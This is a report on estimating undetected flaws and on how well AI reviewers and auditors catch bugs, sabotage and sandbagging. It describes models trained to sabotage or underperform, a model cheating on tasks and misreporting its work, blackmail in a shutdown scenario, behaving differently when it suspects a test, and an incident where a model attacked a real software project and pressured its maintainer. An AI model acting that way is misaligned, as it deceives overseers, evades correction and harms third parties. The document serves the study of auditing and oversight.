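Researchers can estimate how many flaws two reviewers both missed from the overlap between their findings. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see what share of a second catch has marks. If many do, the lake probably contains few fish that escaped both catches. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004) report in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* that the method was introduced to software inspections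 in 1992.

Suppose one reviewer finds 12 flaws, another finds 10, and six are the same. The second reviewer found six of the first reviewer's 12, or half. If they also found the same share of all the flaws, their 10 are half of the total, so there are about 20 flaws. Together the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16, which leaves about four that neither found. In general, if the reviewers find *n*₁ and *n*₂ flaws with *m* in common, the estimated total is *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*.

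The calculation assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find and that the reviewers work independently. If the system also contained 20 flaws too obscure for either reviewer to find, the reviewers would still report 12 and 10 flaws with six in common, and the estimate would still be 20. The real total would be 40, with 24 unseen instead of four.

The estimate is also too low when hard flaws are unlikely, but not impossible, to find. Suppose there are 20 easy flaws that each reviewer has a 50% chance of finding, and 20 hard ones with a 10% chance. Each reviewer would find about 12 flaws (ten easy and two hard), and the two would share about 5.2, nearly all of them easy. The formula gives 12 × 12 / 5.2, or about 28, but there are actually 40. The easy flaws produce a large overlap, which makes both reviewers look more thorough than they are.

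Reviewers who discuss their findings before submitting them will also overlap more, which lowers the estimate. Reviewers who specialise cause the opposite error. If one looks only for security problems and the other only for bias, they may find no flaws in common even if together they have caught nearly everything, and the formula would then divide by zero.

Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, tested capture-recapture estimates on documents whose defects were already known. Software professionals at NASA had inspected eight versions of requirements documents, each with 15 to 29 defects. The researchers grouped the inspectors into teams of different sizes and applied six estimators, some of which allow for some defects being harder to find than others. Most estimates were too low, and no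 method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With three, the jackknife, which the researchers recommend, typically gave a total 27% below the true one.

The jackknife uses the number of flaws that only one reviewer found, since these suggest that others are still hidden. In its simplest form, with *k* reviewers, it adds (*k* − 1)/*k* times that number to the total already found. In the example where two reviewers found 12 and 10 flaws, 10 of the 16 distinct flaws had a single finder, so the estimate is 16 + 5 = 21. Momeu and Sen's 24 audits of the software library found 51 defects, 15 of them only once, so the estimate would be 51 + 15 × 23/24, or about 65. This estimate is rough because the audits used two models and different instructions.

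Estimates of the total number of flaws based on two reviewers' findings can be far too low, as the research audits illustrate. If we treat the average scores as counts, one auditor found 7.2 of the 33 planted flaws and two auditors together found 11.2, so they had about 3.3 in common. Capture-recapture would then put the total at about 16. The two auditors would conclude that they had missed about five flaws, when they had missed about 22.

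Another approach uses the rate at which new problems appear. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, fitted a curve to the results of 11 studies in which people tested or evaluated software for usability problems. They proposed using early results to predict how many problems remain and how many more evaluators would be needed to find them. Like capture-recapture, this method can't count problems that none of the evaluators can recognise, because those problems don't affect the curve.

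Seeded flaws can serve as the marked fish. If an auditor finds eight of ten seeded flaws and 20 real ones, the 80% hit rate suggests there are 25 real flaws in all. Briand and colleagues trace this idea to a proposal by Mills in 1972 and cite later critics who argued that seeded flaws are much easier to find than real ones. If the auditor's hit rate for real flaws were only 40%, there would be 50 in all, and the auditor would have missed 30 instead of five.

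These estimates therefore give better reason to keep looking than to stop. If two reviewers each report ten flaws and only one flaw appears on both lists, many more probably remain, provided the reviewers were looking for the same kinds of flaw. If nine appear on both lists, the reviewers may have found nearly everything, or they may both have found only the easy flaws.

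## What changes when AI does the reviewing or helps with it?

AI reviewers now catch many bugs that human reviewers miss, and the strongest AI reviewers outscored people in the research-sabotage study. But an AI auditor can lose evidence it has collected, and people who work with one tend to accept its output without looking much further.

### What AI code reviewers catch

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 1,000 proposed changes to open-source software, each of which introduced a bug that developers later fixed. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the changes were merged, and the other half were found afterwards. The agents were not told that every change contained a bug. The best agent, running on Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in one of its five most serious comments in 71.9% of cases, for about $3 a review.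 With Claude Opus 4.6, a model from five months earlier, the figure was 47.7%.

Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. Together, the human reviewers and Opus 5 would have caught 82.1%, compared with 50% for the human reviewers alone. The 50% results from how Yang and colleagues chose the cases, so it doesn't measure how good human reviewers are. The cases also leave out bugs that nobody has found yet. The study counted only comments that identified known bugs. Opus 5 made about six comments per review, and some of those that didn't identify a known bug may have been false alarms.

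The agents' hit rates fell by up to 25.5% on 800 changes from two very large private codebases at one company. One reason is that only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines themselves, compared with 46% in the open-source code. The odds of catching a visible bug were 2.6 times the odds of catching one that required knowledge of the rest of the project. Large changes were also harder for the agents, as they are for people. Human reviewers were better than the agents at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, but worse at spotting severe bugs.

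Instructions affect AI reviewers as strongly as they affect people. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) reports that two older models caught a small fraction of 145 planted errors, and that adding one sentence instructing them to verify what they read roughly doubled the number they caught. In Dong's experiments, an AI auditor flagged 10 of 56 defective programs without a sentence instructing it to look for what the visible tests did not cover, and 25 with it. The auditor also flagged about seven more of the 56 correct programs with the added sentence, although that increase could be due to chance.

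The task description also affects what an AI auditor flags. Dong had one check single steps of scientific programs, using the same code with two different descriptions. When the description opened with the whole research problem, the auditor flagged 87.7% of the defective steps and 68.7% of the correct ones, sometimes objecting that one step did not solve the entire problem. When the description named the step as the thing to check, the rates fell to 72.8% and 36.0%.

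### Dangers outside the assigned task

A narrow instruction can make an AI reviewer leave out a serious problem that it would otherwise report, much as radiologists looking for nodules failed to report a gorilla in the scans. For *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) wrote 64 short descriptions of chest scans. Each included a lung nodule and an unrelated, life-threatening finding, such as trapped air compressing a lung. The four models tested almost always included the dangerous finding when asked to report everything significant, but often left it out when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule.

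| Model | Mentioned the dangerous finding when asked about the nodule |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% |

None of the four models mentioned it when told to report only the nodule. They were arguably just following that instruction, but the request for a work-up had not included any instruction to leave things out.

More capable models were not reliably better. On a smaller set of 24 descriptions, GPT-5 gave few usable answers to the nodule questions, and none of them mentioned the danger. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned it at most 9% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in 83% to 96% of cases, even when the instructions forbade it. Shin suggests that companies may differ in how much weight their training gives to following instructions and to reporting dangers.

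When GPT-4o mini was asked to report on the nodule, it left out the dangerous finding for all 24 descriptions. Shin then gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 each report with the original description and asked it to flag any missing critical finding, and it flagged all 24. Sonnet had left out about half of such findings when it was asked to report on the nodule, so being asked a broader question probably explains its success more than any superior ability to notice the danger.

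On 24 descriptions with no hidden danger, the second model raised three false alerts, or 12.5%. If these rates held for 1,000 reports of which 10 left out something critical, the model would restore all 10 omissions and raise about 124 false alerts. Each danger was stated plainly in a short text, so the experiment shows only whether a model mentions a danger it can easily see. The rates may not hold when the danger is subtle.

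### Better tools for an auditing agent

In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues compared tools for an auditing agent that had to identify the behaviour planted in each of 56 test models. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the test model, and in most conditions it had one other tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
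| Simulated user messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Pre-written openings, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three techniques without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The most successful tools are black-box techniques that take the model out of its usual role. In text completion, the model continues a passage of raw text instead of answering a user. It can also write the message a user might send, or continue an answer whose opening words the auditor has chosen. Petri is a separate auditing agent that uses prepared scenarios to hold conversations with a model. Honesty steering is a white-box technique that alters a model's internal activity to make its answers more honest.

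The black-box techniques were useful only when a helper model wrote a varied set of prompts and returned all the results. Without the helper, the agent never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs where it was available. When the agent could choose the opening words of an answer, it often chose words the audited model would probably have used anyway.

Tools often failed to improve the agent's results even when their output, read on its own, pointed to the planted behaviour. Some tools distracted the agent. Under honesty steering, for example, models often falsely admitted to misconduct, and the agent followed these leads. When the agent read Petri's summaries, it questioned the model directly only about a third as often as it did without them. It was better at identifying models that deferred too readily to users (41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without the summaries), but worse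 at identifying models with a strong concern for animal welfare (37 of 64, compared with 60).

In other cases the agent had good evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model cheated at programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. A white-box tool showed activity related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model's planted behaviour was to grow steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation. Petri's summaries described this, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

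The right tool can still make a large difference in a particular case. One model was sceptical of AI regulation only when it discussed specific laws. An agent that could only chat with the model identified this in 1 of 16 attempts. It succeeded in 8 attempts with a white-box tool that listed the model's active features, and in 15 with text completion and a helper model.

These gains depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the test models. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, nine of the 12 added tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Haiku 4.5 is small and no longer recent, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may use the tools better. A developer choosing a tool should still test it with the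 agent that will use it, because a tool can produce useful output without improving the audit.

### Clear evidence, lost in the summary

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the methods Anthropic uses to audit its models before release. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to hide this from auditors. Two other versions were benign.

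Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts of conversations and coding tasks. Sam Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which of the five models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. The auditing agent alone found only one of the three saboteurs.

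The agent summarized each transcript from the other two models and scored it for various kinds of misconduct. These summaries and scores almost always flagged the sabotage correctly. But when the agent combined the transcripts, its overall reports did not identify either model as a saboteur, and the two models' average scores were no higher than those of the benign models.

An average score can hide a few very serious acts. Suppose an agent scores 1,000 transcripts from 1 to 10 for misconduct, and an erratic but benign model averages 3. A saboteur that behaves the same way in 990 transcripts but gets a 10 in each of the other ten would average 3.07. Ordinary differences between models could hide an increase that small, but sorting the transcripts by score would put the ten worst near the top.

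Bowman found most of the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. A score for unprompted bizarre behaviour was especially useful. All five models in the test, including the benign ones, misbehaved in scattered ways more often than publicly released Claude models do, which helped hide the sabotage in the averages. Treutlein and colleagues write that the agent would have succeeded on its own if the benign models had been as well behaved as the released version.

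The test involved only five models and one very experienced auditor. The saboteurs also misbehaved in some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which gave him more chances to catch them. For a different kind of flaw, averages could be more useful than individual transcripts. If a model did slightly poor work on many tasks, each lapse might look like an honest mistake, and only the average would reveal a pattern. Treutlein and colleagues had not seen their auditing agents do that kind of investigation effectively.

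### What people do with AI help

In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could help less experienced auditors. They asked 71 students, most of whom had never done this work, to make an AI shopping assistant fail, for instance by getting it to recommend something dangerous or invent a product's features. Each student worked for 12 minutes alone and 12 minutes with AI help, and about half had the help first. One AI agent suggested messages to send, another flagged possible failures in the finished conversation, and a third drafted the report.

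On average, 4.0% of a student's messages succeeded without help and 14.2% succeeded with it. In total, 11 of 248 messages succeeded without help and 51 of 310 with it. Thirty students did better with help, six did worse, and the other 35 had no success either way.

"Success" here means that the student judged that the assistant had failed. No independent expert checked these judgments, and the flags and draft reports could have influenced them. Part of the rise may therefore come from students being more willing to call an answer a failure. Students also rated 43% of exchanges as high or critical in severity with help, compared with 14% without it.

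The AI detector flagged 275 of the 310 exchanges, but the students counted only 51 as successes. If the students were right, at least 224 of the flags (81%) were false alarms. Yet the students recorded the same category of failure as the detector in 264 of the 275 flagged exchanges, and the same severity in 222. They also submitted 150 of the 160 AI-drafted reports unedited. One student said, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

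Suggested messages seem to have given students ideas as well as saving them effort. They tried an average of 3.3 kinds of attack with help and 2.5 without it. Even the messages they wrote themselves succeeded more often in the session with help (12.9% versus 4.4%), although more lenient judgments could also explain that. But six students reported that the suggestions had narrowed their thinking, and one began to copy the suggestions' style. As a group, the students had already tried every kind of attack without help. AI suggestions might therefore broaden each person's search while making searches across a large team more alike, a possibility that Park and colleagues leave to future research.

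An experiment on code review gives firmer evidence about which flaws people find, because the researchers had planted them. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) gave 29 developers short programs containing problems such as logic errors and misleading documentation. The developers reviewed some programs from scratch and started others with a review by ChatGPT, using the GPT-4 model of the time, or with a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers had written this complete review but presented it as the work of an AI. They analysed 24 reviews from each of the three conditions.

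| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in the final review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Of these, kept from the supplied review | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Added by the developer | 7.7 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Different lines of code with a comment (all 24 reviews) | 484 | 371 | 407 |

Developers who started with ChatGPT's review reported more problems in total, but the extra problems were mostly minor, and the developers added fewer of their own. They concentrated on the lines ChatGPT had already marked, so their reviews of the same program were more alike.

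In a study by Tufano and colleagues, the median developer found 50% of the planted problems, with or without ChatGPT. ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of them on average. If the developers had searched as thoroughly with ChatGPT as without it, and their misses had been independent of ChatGPT's, the final reviews would have contained about 1 − (0.50 × 0.58), or 71%. The gain would have been smaller than that because some problems are hard for everyone. But the developers found almost no planted problems beyond those ChatGPT had listed, which suggests that they searched less.

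Current AI reviewers are much better than GPT-4, and the complete review gives some idea of what happens as they improve. Most developers who received it submitted every planted problem. They did not finish any faster, because they still had to read each comment and check it against the code. They were also no more confident in their reviews.

Tufano and colleagues suggest, but did not test, showing reviewers the AI's comments only after they have submitted their own. This would keep the AI's comments from influencing where reviewers look first. Reviewers would also save no time, so the approach makes most sense where a missed flaw would cause serious harm.

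People who run audits may eventually spend more time supervising AI auditors than searching for flaws. Park and colleagues interviewed four specialists who evaluate AI systems for online shopping, and one already described the job as managing "the red teaming agents". The specialists wanted to know which attacks an auditing agent had tried, whether it had information about recent techniques, and whether they could repeat a successful attack after a fix. Without such records, a drop in failures could mean either that the product had improved or that the auditing agent had changed.

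### Do AI reviewers share the blind spots of the models they check?

The shopping assistant and the agents that helped audit it all ran on versions of Google's Gemini 2.5. If Gemini does not recognise an answer as harmful, the assistant may give it and the detector may then pass it. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) similarly argues that an AI code reviewer from the same model family as the code's writer has had similar training, and without a separate specification can only compare the code with itself.

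Tests on questions and grading tasks suggest that AI models share errors. In one set of results examined by *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Even a different type of AI may not help much, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and AI systems built specifically to make decisions tended to make the same grading errors.

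When the AI judges on a panel share errors, their combined results can look more certain than they are. In up to 28% of the comparisons in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, one system appeared significantly better than another only because the calculation treated the judges' errors as independent.

Reviewing a document or program is a different task from choosing an answer, so direct tests of reviewers are more informative. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by the same Claude model together found 64 of the errors (42.7%), while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 (56.7%). Those last two reviews found 56 and 64 errors individually, and would have found about 96 together if their misses had been independent. The two models therefore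 missed partly different errors, but their misses overlapped more than those of independent reviewers would.

GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. Of the 145 errors on which Song could compare them, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 and the mixed pair found 82, a difference small enough to be chance. The scoring could also have favoured GPT-5.4, because Song matched reviewers' comments to the planted errors partly by Korean keywords, and many of Claude's reviews were in English.

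Review by a different model can make good work worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, write programs for 116 difficult problems. Each model then reviewed its own programs and the other's in separate trials. The reviewer could not run the code and had to submit either the original or a corrected version.

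| Writer | Correct without review | After Claude's review | After Codex's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When reviewing Claude's programs, Codex repaired three and broke 13 that had worked, while Claude repaired 26 of Codex's programs and broke five. Codex also repaired 21 of its own programs and broke six, so it could correct many of its errors without another model's review. Claude's review raised Codex's results only to about the level Claude reached alone. In this experiment, the reviewer's ability and its tendency to raise false alarms seem to have mattered more than whether it was a different model from the one that wrote the program.

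Dong found a large gap between how well the model that wrote the code and a model from another company reviewed it, but a difference in ability could also explain that gap. On the scientific programs, with the step as the task, the model that wrote the code flagged about 26% of the defective steps and 18% of the correct ones, so it barely distinguished between them. The other company's model flagged 72.8% of the defective steps and 36.0% of the correct ones. The code was written by Claude Haiku 4.5, the same small model that ran the AuditBench agent, which might have been a poor reviewer of anyone's code.

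Automated checks based on fixed rules may be more independent than review by another AI model. Dong tested a program that traced every number in a research report back to the results file and the experiment's log. It flagged all 49 reports in which the report, file and log disagreed, but none of the 25 in which all three contained the same false result. An AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25 and gave a sound reason in 21 cases.

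In another test, Dong planted faults in 140 data sets. A program that checked the data against its documentation flagged 92 of them, and an AI auditor flagged 65. Together they flagged 112, close to the 114 expected if they missed faults independently of each other. The program flagged none of the sound data sets, and the AI auditor flagged 2.9% of them.

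## How do audits fare against models trained to hide what they can do?

A team of auditors had 240 person-hours to examine five models, some of which were hiding their abilities, and classified only two of the five correctly. Bowman identified saboteurs in two hours, but those models had not been trained to conceal what they were doing. Sandbagging is also harder to detect than sabotage because it leaves no deleted data or broken code. The only sign is a wrong answer, and models that aren't sandbagging often give wrong answers too.

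Developers use tests of dangerous abilities, such as hacking, to decide which safeguards a model needs, so a model that underperforms on these tests may be released with too few. Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report considers two ways this could happen, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. People could instruct a model to sandbag, or underperform on purpose, or a model could do so by itself, for instance to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces.

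### Five models, two of them sandbagging

The UK AI Security Institute ran its sandbagging game with Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI, and published the results in December 2025. Of the red team's five models, Cedar sandbagged broadly, Oak sandbagged only on hacking challenges, and Baobab, Maple and Yew did not sandbag. The tests covered reasoning, programming, hacking, graduate-level science and tic-tac-toe. A sandbagger had to score at least ten percentage points below its real ability on at least one test, and the red team had to prove this by restoring the missing performance. Models that did not sandbag could still have harmless oddities, such as Maple's occasional switching of languages mid-reasoning.

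The auditors received the five models, the models' test results and a smaller model they knew to be sound. (The paper's credits list five people on the team for the final game, not three or four.) They could not compare the five models with one another or try to work out which public models the red team had started from. A real auditor working with a developer would often have that information. The auditors had 160 person-hours in which they could not train the models, then another 80 in which they could. They began the second period without learning how they had done in the first.

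| Model | Truth | Auditors' confidence in sandbagging, first phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging broadly | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Sound | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Sound | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Sound | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the auditors were right only about Oak. They accused all three models that were not sandbagging and wrote that only Cedar should be deployed, though Cedar was sandbagging. Their verdict on Oak was partly luck, since they were most suspicious of its reasoning (92%), where it was not sandbagging, and less suspicious of its hacking (75%), where it was. In the second phase, they correctly caught Cedar and cleared Maple, but they wrongly cleared Oak.

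These figures, treated as suspicion scores, give an AUROC of 0.33 for the first phase and 0.58 for the second. Five models are too few to show that the auditors were worse than guessing, since someone who tossed a coin for each model would get one or none right 19% of the time. Taylor and colleagues also point out that the auditors probably exaggerated their confidence to meet the conditions for winning. In a real audit, the auditors might have reported being unsure about several models.

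The same methods had worked much better in a trial game, in which the red team made only a token effort. With 40 person-hours and five simpler models, the auditors caught one of the two sandbaggers, became moderately suspicious of the second and accused none of the other three models. So an audit method that works on lightly disguised models may fail against a red team that tries harder.

### What each kind of evidence was worth

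The auditors read the test transcripts by hand and had AI agents compare them with those of the model they knew was sound. In the trial game, this had exposed obviously intentional mistakes. In the final game, they found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts but much that looked suspicious in the sound models' transcripts. One AI agent flagged Baobab's score of 49.9% on the science questions as suspicious, because a model might aim for a score near 50% to avoid attention.

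Yew, the most instructive false alarm, was a copy of the small model that the auditors were using as their example of a sound one, with extra layers that only made it look bigger. The auditors were 95% confident that Yew was sandbagging, partly because it kept repeating commands that had already failed. They had expected a larger model to be more capable, so they mistook its ordinary incompetence for sandbagging.

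The auditors based most of their first-phase verdicts on prompting. They added text before the test questions, including Bible verses and orders to do badly, and looked for surprising rises in the score. They expected a sandbagger to improve more than a sound model. But many prompts helped the sound models just as much, and Cedar improved less than Yew. The known sound model was little use as a benchmark because different models responded to different prompts. The one correct accusation was based on an eight-point rise in Oak's hacking score.

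Trying many prompts also produces false alarms by chance. With 16 of these instructions and 21 combinations of model and test to judge, the auditors had 336 possible comparisons. If random variation produced a suspicious rise in 5% of them, about 17 would look like sandbagging even if no model were sandbagging. Repeating each comparison many times would help, but Taylor and colleagues report that the auditors struggled to do this enough. Attempts to get the models to reveal their own sandbagging also failed.

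The best evidence in the first phase came from probes, simple classifiers that detect a particular pattern in a model's internal activity. The auditors trained the probes on the activity of a model playing an honest or a dishonest character, then checked whether the dishonest pattern appeared during the tests. Cedar's probe scores were clearly raised on many tests, and no other model showed such a consistent rise, but the auditors put the chance that Cedar was sandbagging at only 25%. The auditors of research records similarly put little trust in correct diagnoses they had written down.

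The auditors had some reason to doubt the probes. Harmless habits of speech could trigger them, and the auditors had no reliable way to correct for this. Maple looked suspicious only because the auditors had compared it with a small sample of ordinary conversations, and the difference disappeared when the researchers later used a larger and more varied sample. To check the probes, the auditors told each model to do badly and looked at whether the probe's score rose. Oak's probe failed this check, so they rightly ignored it. Trusting the probes more would have improved the auditors' predictions somewhat, but would not have exposed Oak.

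After the game, the researchers tried more methods, this time knowing which models were sandbagging. One was to add random noise to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to try to disrupt whatever was lowering its performance. The best score with noise averaged 9% above normal on tests where a model was sandbagging and 4% above normal on tests where it was performing well, but the results varied too much to tell the two apart. Sparse autoencoders, which had helped teams in the hidden-objective game, revealed features related to errors and refusals in both sandbagging models. But in the original model, which was not sandbagging, the feature most active during the tests also related to refusals, and an auditor could easily have mistaken it for a sign of sandbagging.

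### Removing sandbagging without detecting it

In the second phase, the auditors could retrain the models. They took one transcript of a stronger model solving a question correctly, trained the suspected model on it repeatedly and ran the test again. Cedar's scores rose sharply, especially on the tests where it had been holding back most. This persuaded the auditors that Cedar was sandbagging.

The auditors ran out of time before they could retrain any model on the hacking challenges. When the researchers retrained Oak on them after the game, its score rose by about 35 percentage points, which they think would have been enough to show that it was sandbagging. A single correct demonstration restored full performance in both sandbagging models. One example can hardly teach a model to hack, so the ability was probably already there and the training only changed whether the model used it.

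Sound models improved as well. Baobab gained ten points on the science questions, so the auditors kept accusing it. The model known to be sound gained ten points on one group of reasoning tasks. At tic-tac-toe, most models reached nearly 100%, because the opponent always made the same moves and a model could copy the game in the demonstration. The size of a gain did not reliably indicate sandbagging either, since Oak had been holding back only 13 points on the hacking challenges.

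A score can rise after retraining because the model had been hiding an ability, had unintentionally failed to use it, or learned something from the demonstration. The auditor sees the same rise in each case. The auditors also trained for many rounds and kept the best result, which would tend to exaggerate the rise for every model.

Removing sandbagging does not require telling these causes apart. Suppose two models each score 40% on a test of hacking ability, one because it is sandbagging and the other because it misunderstood how to submit its answers. After training on one demonstration, each scores 55%. A developer can then use 55% for both when deciding on safeguards, without knowing which one was sandbagging. Unnecessary training does little harm to a model that wasn't sandbagging, but a false accusation could delay its release or discredit the audit.

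Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers retrain models in this way before relying on tests of dangerous abilities. They still want better detection, because a developer that removes sandbagging without detecting it does not learn that its model was deceptive and cannot easily check that the removal worked.

Retraining on one kind of task may not restore performance on another. Training Cedar on a science question raised its hacking score by 17 points, but training Oak on reasoning or programming did not improve its hacking. A developer would need a correct demonstration for each ability it wants to measure, and for open-ended work such as research there may be no agreed correct answer. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good results instead of supplying examples, could replace these demonstrations, but it requires a reliable judge of the results. A model might also perform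 well during training just to avoid being changed by it.

Sandbagging that a model develops by itself may be easier to detect and harder to remove than the game's results suggest. Unlike the test models, such a model might have to reason in writing about when to underperform, and an auditor could read that reasoning. It might also be harder to retrain than the test models were. Both sandbaggers in the final game were versions of Llama 3.3 70B, and all of the tests had clear right answers.

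Retraining is no use for tests of how a model chooses to behave. A developer can train a model to answer hacking questions correctly to find the highest score it can reach. But training a model on an example of honest conduct just before an honesty test would only teach it to pass.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Anthropic reports measurements of it in its system cards, which describe the testing of each new model. It looks for signs that the model suspects a test, both in what the model writes and in its internal activity.

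Recent Claude models often show signs of suspecting that they are being tested, both internally and in what they write. In April 2026, in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests, Claude Mythos Preview showed internal signs of considering that it might be in a test, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of its system card. It also wrote about 30% more comments on being tested than Claude Opus 4.6 had, mainly because it refused more requests and worded its refusals differently. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced such suspicions significantly more than earlier models. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November and sharing one underlying model, voiced them more than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

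Anthropic now also estimates how often this awareness influences what a model does. An investigator reviews each audit transcript using tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the evidence connects the awareness to a concrete choice or action. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes these figures from the Mythos 5.2 system card. They are not comparable with the 29% for Mythos Preview, because that measure did not require the awareness to affect the model's choices.

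The 43% does not show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. This is cheema's main objection. Without such an estimate, cheema argues, readers can't tell how far to discount Anthropic's other findings.

In a simulated office, Claude Sonnet 4.5 learned that an executive planned to shut it down, but it never resorted to blackmail. Anthropic's researchers then switched off patterns in its internal activity associated with ideas such as "fake" and "fictional", and ran the scenario again. This time the model threatened blackmail in some runs, according to NDTV's *AI Behaved Well Until Scientists Made It Think Nobody Was Watching*. Anthropic concluded that knowledge of the test may have contributed to the original good behaviour. The result is not conclusive, because altering a model's internal activity can have other effects.

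A simpler experiment changed only the instructions. The blogger peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of attempts to 7%. Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used one task and took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings tentative.

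Fable 5.2 also cheated in only about 10% of attempts across a set of such traps, a third of the rate for Opus 5.5. But it did cheat on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, so the low rate may partly reflect an ability to spot traps. A human reviewer, peralice, at first thought an automatic grader was wrong to mark the attempts as cheating, because the model's account of its work sounded honest. Accepting that account would have made the model look even better, but closer inspection showed that it did not match the code.

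Recognising a test can also distort measures of a model's ability, sometimes upwards. BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model recognised the test and decrypted the answers, which would make it seem better at searching than it was.

### When the test was real

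Models can also mistake a real environment for a test. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Mythos 5, which had access to the open internet, to retrieve protected information from a simulated computer network. After its first attempts failed, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project on GitHub and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. The attack did not succeed. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the Institute's security team discovered the problem on 28 July, when it noticed unusual data transfers leaving the research systems.

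For a second report, published on 23 October, the Institute gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of what it had done so far and let it continue. In some replays, the researchers edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that this did not lower the attack rate. In other replays, the researchers asked the model whether continuing would be harmful, and it often agreed that it would.

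Mythos 5 sometimes justified the attack by wrongly concluding that its targets were simulated, but it never mistook a simulated target for a real one. The Institute calls this motivated reasoning, since the errors all favoured carrying on with the task. Auditors therefore can't assume that what a model writes about whether it is being tested explains its behaviour. One sentence about testing greatly reduced Fable 5.2's cheating, while repeated statements that the target was real had no such effect on Mythos 5.

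Anthropic separately replayed the incident from one point in the transcript. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The Institute also found that newer Claude models attacked less often, but these models more often said they were in a test. Some of the improvement may disappear when the models believe the situation is real.

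### What a clean result means when the model suspects a test

If a model behaves well while saying that it suspects a test, the auditor learns that it can recognise and produce good behaviour, but remains uncertain how it would behave without the suspicion. Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. A dangerous model would misbehave in the test 90% of the time if it believed the situation was real, and a safe model never would. If the model believes the situation is real and behaves well, the chance that it is dangerous falls to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.80), or about 2%. But if a dangerous model would always behave well once it recognised the test, and this one did recognise it, the chance is still 20%.

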